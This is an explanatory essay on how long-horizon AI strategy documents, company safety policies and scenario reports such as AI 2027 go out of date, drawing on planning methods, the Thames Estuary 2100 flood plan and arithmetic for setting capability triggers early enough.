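# Keeping long-horizon AI strategy documents useful when events overtake them

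## What these documents promise and how they go out of date

Governments, AI companies and independent researchers publish documents about where artificial intelligence is heading and what to do about it. Many of these cover a period of years. A government sets aims for a decade, a company decides now how it will handle models it has not yet built, and a group of forecasters describes events that have not happened. But the abilities of AI systems change within months, so people often rely on these documents in circumstances their writers never saw.

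A document is stale when someone who follows it would act on an assumption that is no longer true. Age alone does not make it stale, and neither does a mistake. An obsolete figure in a preface does no harm if nobody bases a decision on it.

### Three kinds of document

National AI strategies have the longest record. These are government documents that set aims, actions and often dates for AI across a country. Radu's *The second generation of national AI strategies* counts more than 60 countries with one, and eight governments that issued an updated strategy or action plan between 2020 and 2022, after first efforts in 2017–2019. The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) is typical. The Office for AI, a government team, published it to "guide action over the next ten years" and included tasks for departments and regulators to carry out over the next three, six and twelve months. The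 strategy was also meant to show investors and companies what kind of regulation to expect.

A company safety policy is an AI developer's published account of how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, explains that this meant Anthropic would pause if it could not get the safeguards ready in time. The policy has no end date because its horizon is defined by levels of ability rather than years. Its first users are the company's own staff, who must have certain safeguards in place before a launch. Anthropic (2026) also hoped that rivals would copy the policy and that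 legislators would borrow from it, and to a fair extent both did.

Scenario reports are narratives of how AI might develop, with dates attached, written to inform present decisions. The best known is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025). It follows a fictional company from mid-2025 as its AI systems take over more and more of its research, then splits into two endings, a "slowdown" and a "race". Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and the group, now the AI Futures Project, drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They aimed to predict accurately and said they were not recommending a course of action. They invited readers to argue with the scenario and offered prizes for the best alternatives. Rodriguez and Cox put its audience in the millions, including the US vice president, JD Vance. Kokotajlo testified to a US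 Senate subcommittee in September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. By then the group had published a successor, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which does recommend a course of action, so a scenario report can be a forecast or a proposal.

### How developers measure a model

Anyone who writes "once AI can do such-and-such" needs a way to tell when it can. A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. The most common form is the benchmark, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* defines as a set of standardized tasks and metrics. Benchmarks are quicker than other evaluations, such as specialists' attempts to get dangerous help from a model and laboratory trials that compare people working with and without one. Companies use these results in their safety policies to judge whether a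 model has reached a capability threshold, a described level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards.

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a cruder measure. It is counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kokotajlo and colleagues give about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, a nearly seventyfold rise between two generations of OpenAI's models. A developer can estimate the number before training begins, and nobody has to agree on what counts as dangerous. But compute is only an input, and better training methods produce the same ability from fewer operations. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of AI progress to such methods. A fixed compute limit therefore allows more capable models over time.

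### Five ways of going stale

Sometimes a document goes out of date because the facts behind it change. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that large language models were "essentially chat interfaces" when it wrote its first policy. By 2026 they could browse the web, run code and take long series of actions on their own. A safeguard that only screens answers to questions does not cover those actions. Annual publication may be too slow to keep up with such changes. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, on an interim update to the International AI Safety Report, cites a study of software and research tasks. Between January and August 2025, the length of task that the best systems could complete in half of their attempts grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours.

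Dates can also slip while the order of events holds. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the pace in the group's scenario, though most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, every interval in the scenario takes about 50% longer. The run from automated coding to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), which the scenario places within 2027, would then begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. The scenario remains nearly as useful for learning the order of events, but deadlines taken from it are too early.

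A subtler failure occurs when the measures can no longer distinguish between systems. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), models now score near the top within months on evaluations that their makers expected to stay hard for years. Once every leading model does so, the test can no longer rank them. Anthropic ran into a worse version of this problem with biological weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but a pass does not establish that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. The threshold is still in the policy, but there is no longer a reliable way to tell which side of it a model is on.

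Some promised safeguards also prove impossible to carry out. Anthropic left its strictest safeguards largely undefined in 2023 because they concerned models several generations away. In 2026 it conceded that a single company might find the protections it had sketched "outright impossible". Its example was preventing the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The research organisation RAND had described a security level, SL5, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, and judged it "currently not possible". Better forecasting would not have helped, because even if the danger arrived as predicted, the company would still be unable to do what the policy required.

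Finally, the authority or coalition behind a document can disappear. Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune* that President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI safety after taking office in January 2025 and commissioned an AI Action Plan of more than 90 recommendations in its place. No discovery about AI had refuted the order, so an official still working from it would have had the technical facts right but would no longer have had the government's backing to carry out its instructions.

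### Being wrong and being useless

How much these documents got right is a poor measure of their value, because a forecast can miss its date and still direct attention well. An earlier scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021 got many things wrong, as Kokotajlo and colleagues admit. But it also anticipated export controls on AI chips, training runs costing $100 million and models that reason step by step more than a year before ChatGPT, so a reader in 2021 would have been watching several of the right things.

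When *AI 2027* was published, its scenario already ran ahead of the median forecast of its lead writer, Kokotajlo. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. The team kept 2027 because it was still the single most likely year and because changing it "would be annoying". Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, which makes it a scenario to prepare for rather than one to expect on schedule.

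Some uses hardly depend on the date. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends testing a policy proposal by trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better; the group thinks many proposals fail this test. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues for comparing strategies across several possible futures, as a complement to forecasting. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) proposes that public institutions design their governance to stay usable whether progress slows, continues at its current rate or speeds up.

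Errors in these documents can still do harm. A team that believes it has six months will choose different safeguards from one that believes it has three years, and if the belief is wrong, the choice probably is too. How much an error matters depends largely on which claim fails, which a tally of hits and misses doesn't show. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, by 2027. It rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track and only one as clearly wrong, but the wrong one, that openly available models would fade, bears on the core of the essay's geopolitical argument.

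Strategy documents that stay accurate without being useful are just as common, and harder to notice. The UK Government based its 2021 strategy on the assumptions that AI depends on people, data, compute and finance, that it will become mainstream in much of the economy, and that regulation will need to keep pace. Five years later these are hard to fault, but they are too general to settle any particular decision. The strategy also commits the government to taking the long-term risk of AGI seriously, but the action attached is mostly to coordinate work on assessing that risk. If the assessment is alarming, the passage will still be accurate, but the official who receives the assessment won't find a next step in it.

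### Three remedies

Versioning means issuing numbered, dated editions, keeping the old ones public and recording what changed and why. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a changelog that covers nine editions in under three years. For some editions, Anthropic also publishes a redline, a copy of the text with the changes marked. Versioning is meant to correct outdated facts and replace measures that no longer work, and the archive lets outsiders check what the author used to promise. It does not determine when the author revises the document, or whether the new text is stricter or looser than the old.

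A conditional commitment has the form "if X happens, we will do Y". Anthropic built its 2023 policy on this principle. For example, if a model could assist in the creation of biological weapons, the company should introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. This form is meant to solve the problem of slipping dates, since the duty applies whenever the event happens, whether in 2026 or 2030. But someone has to be able to tell that X has happened, which is harder when tests are saturated, and Y has to be possible, which the SL5 problem puts in doubt.

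A signpost is something planners watch because a change in it would show that an assumption is failing. A trigger is the value of the signpost at which a stated action, or a revision of the document itself, must begin. Revision triggers are meant to counter inertia, the habit of working from a document after its assumptions have failed because no one has a duty to reopen it. The more familiar alternative is the calendar review, which is due on a fixed date regardless of events. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) rates a clear process for regular review just below its top grade, which it reserves for processes that include "triggers for review based on specific technological advancements".

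*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) recommends that a governing document state which events end its validity, how soon someone must re-examine it even if none of those events occurs, and who has to start the process. Zietsman takes the idea from aviation, where a qualified software tool loses its status in a changed operating environment unless the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent. The paper promotes Zietsman's own framework and offers an analogy, not a trial of the method on AI documents. Still, naming a responsible person seems right, because otherwise people may notice a triggering event without anyone having to act on it.

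None of the three does much about vanished authority. A new government can ignore a trigger as easily as it can revoke an order.

### The evidence and its main limit

Evidence on whether these remedies work comes from dated records: successive editions of a policy, forecasts later compared with events, and accounts of what authors did when a condition they had written down came true. Older fields of planning have theory and longer histories to draw on, but these are not about AI.

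AI strategy documents have a short track record. Most of them are under four years old, *AI 2027* came out about twenty months ago, and the UK's ten-year strategy is only halfway through its term.

Authors also do much of the grading themselves. They choose which sentences count as predictions and what would count as a hit, and hindsight can bias both choices. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) found that their largest error concerned how much the public cares about AI, and wondered whether they should have picked a better way to measure it. They may be right about the survey they used, but a forecaster with a bad score would be inclined to think so anyway. Self-grading is not always favorable, since in the same update they marked their mid-2026 chapter on China as more of a miss. There are still few outside graders. The scorecard for *Situational Awareness*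 publishes in advance the evidence that would reverse each verdict, a safeguard that any grader could copy.

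## Planning theory on assumptions, signposts and triggers

Signposts and triggers come from people who had to plan for much longer periods than most AI strategies cover. Army planners wrote doctrine for wars thirty years away, and flood engineers build walls that have to last for generations. Some planners in both fields stopped trying to predict the most likely future and instead identified the assumptions their plans depended on.

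### Assumption-Based Planning

RAND developed Assumption-Based Planning around 1990 for the US Army, whose planners had been extrapolating current trends. Those trends stopped being a useful guide when the Soviet empire collapsed. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets out five steps for finding what a plan depends on and preparing for those things to change. The method is mainly for improving plans, so it needs an existing one to start from.

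The work begins with a list of assumptions. An assumption is any assertion about the future that underlies what an organisation does or plans to do. The definition includes assertions that people regard as facts, because the most dangerous assumptions are guesses that an organisation has come to treat as facts. An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change its plans significantly if it turned out false. For example, the Army worked hard to prepare to fight alongside allies, but the assumption that it would have them was not important in this sense, because its plans would have stayed the same if it had to fight alone. The assumption that its long-range weapons would work was important, because its doctrine depended on them.

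Organisations rarely write such assumptions down. The RAND team read the Army's draft doctrine, interviewed the people who wrote it and listed 23 assumptions, 15 stated and eight unstated. Dewar and colleagues consider only the unstated ones arguably important among the examples they print. To find unstated assumptions, they recommend looking for sentences that record a choice. "We will stress offensive operations" is useful because the Army could have stressed defence, so it must have believed something about the world that made attack better. A promise to produce soldiers of the highest quality is less useful, because no army would choose the opposite.

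The planners then ask which of the important assumptions could fail within the period of the plan. To keep experts from simply projecting current events forward, the team told 16 of them to imagine waking from a thirty-year sleep, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before working out the Army's job in it. Their questions, such as whether the United States was still the world's policeman, revealed which changes they thought possible and relevant. Dewar and colleagues warn against deleting unlikely items at this stage. A few years earlier, the disappearance of the threat in Europe would have been an obvious item to delete.

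For each vulnerable assumption, the planners choose signposts. Dewar and colleagues also use "signpost" for the critical value, which later writers call a trigger. A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake. Planners could find such signposts for weapons technology, because a rival usually demonstrates a new system well before fielding it. Finding them for political change was harder. Participants at an Army workshop tried and failed to name one event that would clearly show that the Army was losing its leading role in keeping global stability. United Nations troops might intervene in one conflict, or in three out of four, and it would still be unclear whether the Army was losing that role.

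The last two steps produce actions. A shaping action tries to control whether the assumption holds, usually by keeping it true. For the long-range weapons, that meant paying for research to defeat whatever countermeasures an enemy might develop. A hedging action prepares the organisation for the assumption's failure. In Dewar and colleagues' example, the hosts of a picnic can't stop the rain, but before it starts they can clear a space indoors and decide who will carry what. Hedging takes the most work, because planners must plan again as though the assumption had already failed. The RAND team strongly recommends describing a fictional world in which the assumption has failed, in enough detail to make the failure vivid. Other planners can use the world described in a scenario report such as *AI 2027*.

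Their best example comes from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering an expensive platform in the Troll gas field off Norway. The investment depended on high gas prices, which depended partly on an informal European agreement to buy no more than 35% of the region's gas from the Soviet Union. Shell's planners wrote a scenario in which the Soviet Union reformed and the limit disappeared, and they listed potential reformers to watch, including Mikhail Gorbachev. The company worked to cut the platform's cost and avoided buying other oil companies at premium prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves at half their price six months earlier. Dewar and colleagues took the story from Peter Schwartz, who had led scenario planning at Shell, and they don't say how many Shell scenarios led nowhere.

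Ten vulnerable assumptions can fail in 1,023 combinations, so Dewar and colleagues advise planners to treat each failure separately unless a particular combination clearly needs attention. This simplification matters more for AI than it did for the Army, because several assumptions in an AI strategy are likely to fail together. If AI systems start doing much of the research that improves them, the strategy's dates become too late, its tests become too easy and safeguards designed for weaker models stop working within the same few months. A planner who has hedged against each failure separately may then need the same staff for every hedge at once.

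### The method applied to one sentence

The UK's 2021 strategy says that the government "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. "Non-aligned" means the system's goals differ from those its makers intended. The words "long term" imply that AGI will not arrive within the life of the strategy, or at least that the government will have years to respond once it sees AGI coming.

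That assumption is important because the main action attached to it was to coordinate work on assessing the risk. A government that expected AGI within five years would have needed staff who could test models and ministers with the power to act on the results. The assumption is also vulnerable, because the strategy runs to 2031 and AGI could arrive before then, whether or not one expects it to.

One signpost would be the length of task that AI systems can complete on their own. Another would be the share of AI companies' own research that AI performs, which bears more directly on how fast things could change. But much of that information comes from the companies, so the government would need a right to check it. A trigger could then require, for example, that once systems complete month-long projects in half of their attempts, the responsible minister tell Parliament within sixty days whether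 the strategy still stands.

Britain has little control over the pace of AI development worldwide, which limits its shaping actions. It could fund research on keeping AI systems aligned and press for international limits. It has more room to hedge. Officials could draft emergency legislation in advance, rehearse a crisis and settle which minister decides. If those steps were written down, an official who received an alarming risk assessment would know what to do next.

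This method would be hard to apply to much of a typical strategy. Dewar and colleagues tried it on an early Army list of every modernisation project worth having if money were no object. They learned little, because the list covered almost anything that could happen and so rested on very general assumptions. Planners can see what a plan depends on only after they have made hard choices. An AI strategy that promises more skills, data and computing power and better regulation, without ranking them, is similar to that list. The government has to decide what it would give up before anyone can set useful triggers for the strategy.

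### Routes that branch over time

Assumption-Based Planning produces a list of things to watch and things to do, but it gives less guidance on how one decision limits the next. If a city builds houses up to its river wall, for example, the wall will be harder to raise later. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines signposts and triggers with a method for putting actions in order.

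Their central concept is the adaptation tipping point, the conditions under which an action no longer meets its stated objective. If a sea wall can cope with half a metre of sea-level rise, that is its tipping point, whatever year the sea reaches it. That year, which they call the action's sell-by date, depends on how fast the sea rises. They estimate it from the spread of dates across many simulated futures. The estimate can be rough, such as 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

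The planners then draw a map like a metro map, where time runs from left to right and each action has its own line. A line ends at a terminal when the action reaches its tipping point. Transfer stations before the terminal show which other actions are still available. In one invented example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and the planners can switch to any of four actions. Two of these last the full century in every scenario, and a third does so in all but one. The fourth lasts about five years, after which the planners must switch again. A scorecard beside the map compares the costs and side effects of the nine possible routes. A decision-maker can therefore see whether a cheap action would lead to another decision soon or close off a route that might be needed later.

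The map is useful only if someone changes lines in time. Haasnoot and colleagues use triggers to prompt that change. When a trigger is crossed, planners may need to make a small adjustment, take up an unexpected opportunity or, if the plan's assumptions are clearly no longer valid, reassess the whole plan. Because any new action takes time to prepare, the trigger has to come before the tipping point. If a city waits until its wall is too low before starting work, it will lack adequate protection during construction.

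Company safety policies have the same parts. A set of safeguards is an action, and the level of model ability at which it stops being adequate is its tipping point. National strategies usually list actions without specifying at what point each stops being enough or what should replace it.

None of this proves that adaptive plans work better. Haasnoot and colleagues tested their method by drawing up a plan for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands, which showed that the method could be applied to a real problem but not that the Dutch would be better off. They quote Dewar and colleagues, who admitted that watching a single plan over time can't prove a method's worth "unless there is a competing parallel plan". A country can't try two plans on the same coast at the same time. RAND used a more practical test, whether planners found the method useful, and called Assumption-Based Planning a success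 on that basis, though planners can like a method that doesn't improve their decisions.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The longest-running real example is the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which protects London from flooding. The Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk from rivers and the sea in England, published it in 2012 with several possible routes to the end of the century. According to the agency's monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the estuary's defences protect 1.42 million people and £321 billion worth of homes. Every five years the agency checks ten indicators, from sea level and the condition of flood walls to public attitudes, and every ten years it revises the whole plan. In principle, only the deadline for each new wall changes, not its height.

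The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in east London, has the clearest threshold. The agency closes the gates when a high tide might overtop the walls upstream. Every closure takes time away from maintenance, and too many would make the barrier unreliable, so the agency set a limit of 50 closures a year on average. Higher walls upstream would let it leave the gates open on more tides, so the deadline for raising the walls depends on when closures would otherwise pass the limit.

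The plan's first full update appeared in April 2023, and the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists what changed.

| | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | by 2040 | by 2040 |
| Time needed to plan that work | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | by 2065 | by 2050 |
| Decide on the barrier's replacement or upgrade | by 2050 | by 2040 |
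| Have the chosen option working | by 2070 | by 2070 |

The agency moved the upstream deadline without waiting for closures to rise. Its 2021 review had found no statistically significant increase in their annual number, which varies widely: there were 50 in 2013–14, but most years had five or fewer. A trigger based on the observed count would therefore have given no reason to act. Brand and Haigh, in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, attribute the change to a model that simulates future closures under different tides, storms and forecasting errors. Together with new climate data, the model showed that the limit would arrive earlier than the agency had thought.

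The deadline for the downstream work stayed at 2040, but the agency had learned that planning would take two to three times as long as it had allowed. Planning therefore has to start between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035. A plan can become urgent without any news about the danger if planners learn that the work will take longer than they assumed.

Even the revised dates may already be outdated. In August 2026, The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that senior agency officials think the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. The report also put closures at 50 a year by 2035, and construction of a new barrier at up to 30 years. If those figures are right and construction takes the full 30 years, the decision should come by 2030 at the latest, and for a barrier needed in 2050 it should have come in 2020. The plan schedules the decision for 2040. Closures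 would also reach the limit 15 years before the deadline for the upstream walls, unless the agency reduces them in other ways, such as by no longer closing the barrier to protect west London from river floods. These are officials' views reported in a newspaper, and the agency says only that it is assessing its options. But they suggest that a plan with ten indicators and regular reviews can still fall behind little more than three years after an update.

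Knowing the right date also doesn't ensure that the wall gets built. The agency is responsible for maintaining only 12% of the estuary's fixed defences, or 39% by length. Councils, companies and private landowners look after the rest. An 1879 law lets the agency enforce upkeep in London, but the agency has no express power to make owners do the work outside the area the law covers. In *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, Rosanes reports doubts inside the agency about whether the upstream plan is feasible, given how many landowners it involves. The *Financial Times* report put the cost of a new barrier at £20 billion or more, over twice earlier public estimates, and nobody has settled how to pay for it.

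The Thames planners worked under easier conditions than AI planners do. Tide gauges have recorded the estuary's level for more than a century. It rose by about 1.4 millimetres a year on average between 1911 and 2018, and by about 3.6 millimetres a year from 1990. AI capability has no agreed unit like the millimetre, and developers can train their models to do well on a particular test, whereas measuring the sea does not change its level. The difference in pace is even greater. The updated Thames plan was due in 2022 and came out in April 2023, which hardly matters for a barrier needed decades later. If an AI capability doubles every four months, even a four-month delay means that models are twice as capable when the document reaches its readers as they were when it was written.

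### How early a trigger must be

Suppose that a measure of some dangerous capability doubles every four months, and that a developer needs twelve months after seeing the trigger crossed to complete an evaluation, make a decision and put safeguards in place. In those twelve months the measure doubles three times, which multiplies it by eight. For the safeguards to be ready when the model reaches the dangerous level, the trigger has to be set at one eighth of that level.

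With lead time L and doubling time T, the trigger should be set at 2^(−L/T) of the dangerous level. If danger begins when a model can complete projects that take a person 160 hours, roughly a working month, and the lead time is three doublings, the trigger is 20 hours. A model at that level can do a few days' work and may seem harmless, so the people who must act on the trigger will find it hard to justify the expense.

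Now suppose progress speeds up and the measure doubles every three months. The same three doublings take nine months, so the developer gets nine months' notice for a job that takes twelve. By the time the safeguards are ready, the model is at twice the dangerous level. To keep twelve months' notice, the developer should have set the trigger at one sixteenth of the dangerous level, or 10 hours in the example.

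| Doubling time | Trigger that gives 12 months' notice | Notice from a trigger at one eighth |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | one quarter | 18 months |
| 4 months | one eighth | 12 months |
| 3 months | one sixteenth | 9 months |
| 2 months | one sixty-fourth | 6 months |

The four-month figure is realistic, since task length doubled roughly every four months between January and August 2025. The trigger is very sensitive to this number, which nobody can be sure of a year ahead. Even with a conditional commitment, the author has to forecast the rate of progress to decide where to set the trigger.

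Other errors also shorten the notice. If a test understates a model's ability by half, perhaps because the testers gave the model poor tools, its true level is already one quarter when the result reads one eighth, and four of the twelve months are gone. If the developer tests only every four months, a model can pass the trigger just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. To cover that gap, the trigger has to move from one eighth to one sixteenth. Capability may also jump between models, so that one is safely below the trigger and the next is already past the dangerous level. The calculation also needs a measure on which "one eighth" is meaningful, such as task length. A score of 10% on a biology exam isn't one eighth as dangerous as a score of 80%.

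A developer could protect itself by setting the trigger very low, at one sixty-fourth. If the doubling time then stayed at four months, the developer would have to start two years before the danger, twice as early as necessary. It might also be protecting against a threat it doesn't yet understand.

Shortening the lead time is usually the better remedy. Suppose the developer designs and rehearses its safeguards in advance, so the whole response takes six months. The trigger can then be set at about 35% of the dangerous level, where the warning is much more convincing. If the doubling time falls from four months to three, the safeguards are late by six weeks rather than three months. In Dewar and colleagues' terms, the advance work is a hedging action, and it makes the plan less dependent on forecasts of the pace.

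### How if-then commitments reached AI policy

Planners of this kind wrote triggers for decades before AI companies adopted a similar approach. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and was then called ARC Evals, promoted the approach in 2023, the year Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to define thresholds at which the risks from their models would become intolerable without further safeguards. Holden Karnofsky then made the general case to a policy audience in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. His view was not disinterested, because Anthropic had pioneered the approach and he is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company.

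In Karnofsky's version, a developer commits to having certain protections in place if a model gains a given capability, and to delaying the model if those protections aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure users could not easily get that help from it.

Conditional promises are politically attractive because people can support them without agreeing on how soon the danger will come, or whether it will come at all. Someone who thinks a dangerous model is decades away gives up little by promising safeguards for it, while someone who expects it next year gets a promise that will soon apply. Developers can also keep releasing models that fall short of the threshold. This is a good argument for signing, but it may also explain why companies signed so readily. Signing is easy when the condition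 seems remote, so it doesn't show that a company will keep its promise once the condition is met.

The promise to delay also changes the lead-time calculation. London can't stop the sea from rising, so starting work late would leave the city inadequately protected for years. An AI developer, however, decides when to train and release its own models. If they reach a threshold before the safeguards are ready, it can pause, and the delay costs the company money instead of exposing the public. A badly placed trigger is therefore much less dangerous when the developer will pause if necessary. But a developer can pause only its own models, and the pause is the part of the promise that a company under competitive pressure has most reason to drop.

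The planning literature also has no equivalent of a party that is reluctant to keep its promise. Dewar and colleagues wrote for an army that wanted its own plan to succeed. Their planners identify what could go wrong, and the organisation's leaders decide what to do about it. An if-then commitment has to bind those leaders even if they later want to abandon it. A well-chosen signpost doesn't help with that, because a company can see the trigger crossed, publish the result and then rewrite the promise.

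### Acting without waiting for a trigger

An alternative, robust decision making, is to choose actions that turn out acceptably in a wide range of futures. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how analysts run computer models hundreds or thousands of times to see how a plan performs under different conditions, instead of optimising it for a best estimate. Statistical analysis of the runs then helps them compare plans. These can include adaptive plans with triggers, but the approach puts more emphasis on choosing actions that don't depend on detecting change.

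The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give similar advice for AI in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and think that, if they are right, drastic measures against superintelligence would be harmful. They recommend making society more resilient, meaning better able to cope with harm when it happens. Much of that work doesn't involve changing AI models. For example, a bank that can stop fraudulent payments is safer whether a person or an AI wrote the scam email. Stronger defences against computer intrusion and disease outbreaks would be worth having even if AI progress stalled.

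A rough calculation shows when it is better to buy a safeguard now than to wait for a trigger. Let c be the cost of the safeguard, H the harm if it is missing, p the chance that the danger arrives and m the chance that the trigger then comes too late. Acting now costs c. Waiting costs p × (c + mH) on average, because the developer pays for the safeguard only if the danger arrives but sometimes suffers the harm as well. Acting now is cheaper when c × (1 − p) is less than p × m × H. If the danger has a 50% chance of arriving and the trigger then has a 20% chance of coming too late, acting now is cheaper if the safeguard costs less than 20% of the harm. If the trigger has only a 2% chance of coming too late, the limit drops to 2% of the harm.

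The formula shows what the choice depends on, although it leaves out false alarms and, as advocates of robust decision making would object, nobody knows p. A conditional plan suits an expensive response and a signal that people can trust. The case for acting early gets stronger as the signal becomes less reliable or the response takes longer to put in place. Dewar and colleagues reach much the same conclusion without probabilities. They would postpone an action only if warning will come early enough, or if the organisation can act quickly after the assumption fails. With AI, often neither condition holds, because the measures are poor and the best safeguards take years.

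Resilience also has limits, because it depends on society surviving the harm well enough to recover. That is a reasonable expectation for fraud but not for an engineered pandemic. For some decisions, no option does well in every future. If AI develops slowly and its dangers remain modest, publishing model weights helps outside researchers and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, as Narayanan and Kapoor stress. But publication can't be undone, even if the model can help someone make a biological weapon. A government that must set one rule for both cases needs a condition that separates them, even if the test for it is imperfect.

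The two kinds of advice therefore suit different parts of the same plan. Securing model weights against theft takes years and guards against ordinary spies as well as future catastrophes, so it is worth starting before any threshold is in sight. A company can halt a training run within a day, but doing so is expensive if the danger isn't real, so it makes sense to wait for evidence.

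## Scenario reports graded against events

A planner who waits for evidence needs to know whether events are ahead of or behind schedule, and a scenario report provides a schedule to compare them with. Since *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its authors, rival forecasters and some of its readers have graded it and drawn quite different conclusions from much the same facts.

### How the authors arrived at 65%

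In February 2026, AI Futures Project checked its scenario's numerical predictions for 2025. For each prediction, the group estimated a pace of progress, which is 1 if reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 if it moved half as fast. The predictions covered computing power, test scores, the length of coding tasks that models can finish, company finances and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Company finances were fairly close to schedule. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario, though its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. Test scores were well behind. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. Computing power was mostly on schedule, except possibly for the largest single training run, which the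 group thought had hardly grown since OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. The average pace across all 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%. The group instead combined the predictions within each category and then averaged the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. It did this because most of its uncertainty is about what models can do with a given amount of computing power, so it didn't want seven predictions about the power itself to dominate the result. That seems right, and the group chose the less flattering figure, but the grouping lowered the headline figure by about 9 to 17 points compared with the simple average.

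The scenario's grade for coding tasks depends on which curve counts as its prediction. METR, the evaluation organisation, measures the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, based on how long the task would take a person. This length grew slightly faster than in a central run of the scenario's forecasting model, but only 66% as fast as in the published graph, because the graph contained an error.

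Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the software side of AI research, scored lowest, at 17% of the predicted pace. This was mostly because the group decided after publishing that AI had been less useful to researchers in early 2025 than it had assumed. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose forecasters think AI is speeding up research by 10% and predict 20% by the end of the year. They later conclude that the true figure was 2% at the start of the year and 12% at the end. The speedup grew by ten percentage points, as predicted, but measured from the original 10% estimate it grew by only two, which is 20% of the predicted pace.

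One such mark can lower the whole grade. If five categories counted equally and averaged 62%, with uplift at 17%, the other four would average about 73%. Readers who want to know how far AI has come should include uplift in the average, because AI was less useful than in the scenario. To judge how fast AI is progressing, they should correct the starting figure first.

The group also graded the text of the story and marked most of it correct. One miss was the leading company's advantage over its rivals. It was three to nine months in the scenario, but the group now put it at two months or less. Some of the hits were easy. The authors acknowledged that companies were already writing specifications of how their models should behave when the scenario described them doing so. In the scenario, developers also update their models "frequently". One reader took this to mean daily or weekly, and complained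 that the authors had never defined it.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the estimated pace had risen to between 70% and 90% by August 2026. Some of the rise was real, since AI companies' revenue now exceeded the scenario's by a wider margin. But the group had also dropped old predictions from the list, including the mid-2025 test scores, which were among the worst results in February. The February and August grades therefore cover different predictions, so comparing them may overstate how much progress had sped up.

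### What outsiders counted

A reader with no ties to the authors runs a tracker of 53 predictions from the scenario. In April 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule and ten as on track, for a total of 27, or 51%. It listed only four as behind, with 13 "emerging" and nine not yet testable. The share rises to 61% if the untestable predictions are excluded, and to 87% if the "emerging" ones are excluded too. The person who runs the tracker thinks most of the scenario's predictions about capability are late, while those about security and government are on time or early. The tracker's count gives every prediction the same weight, so a late prediction about coding ability, on which the rest of the story depends, counts no more than a late prediction about a contract.

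FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compares passages from the scenario with the news. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, is only partly an outsider, because its forecasters were the most cautious contributors to the timeline forecast published with *AI 2027*. A year later, they found many of the scenario's predictions "scarily close" to reality. Their main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws in April 2026. As the scenario had described, this ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from an effort to train the model for hacking.

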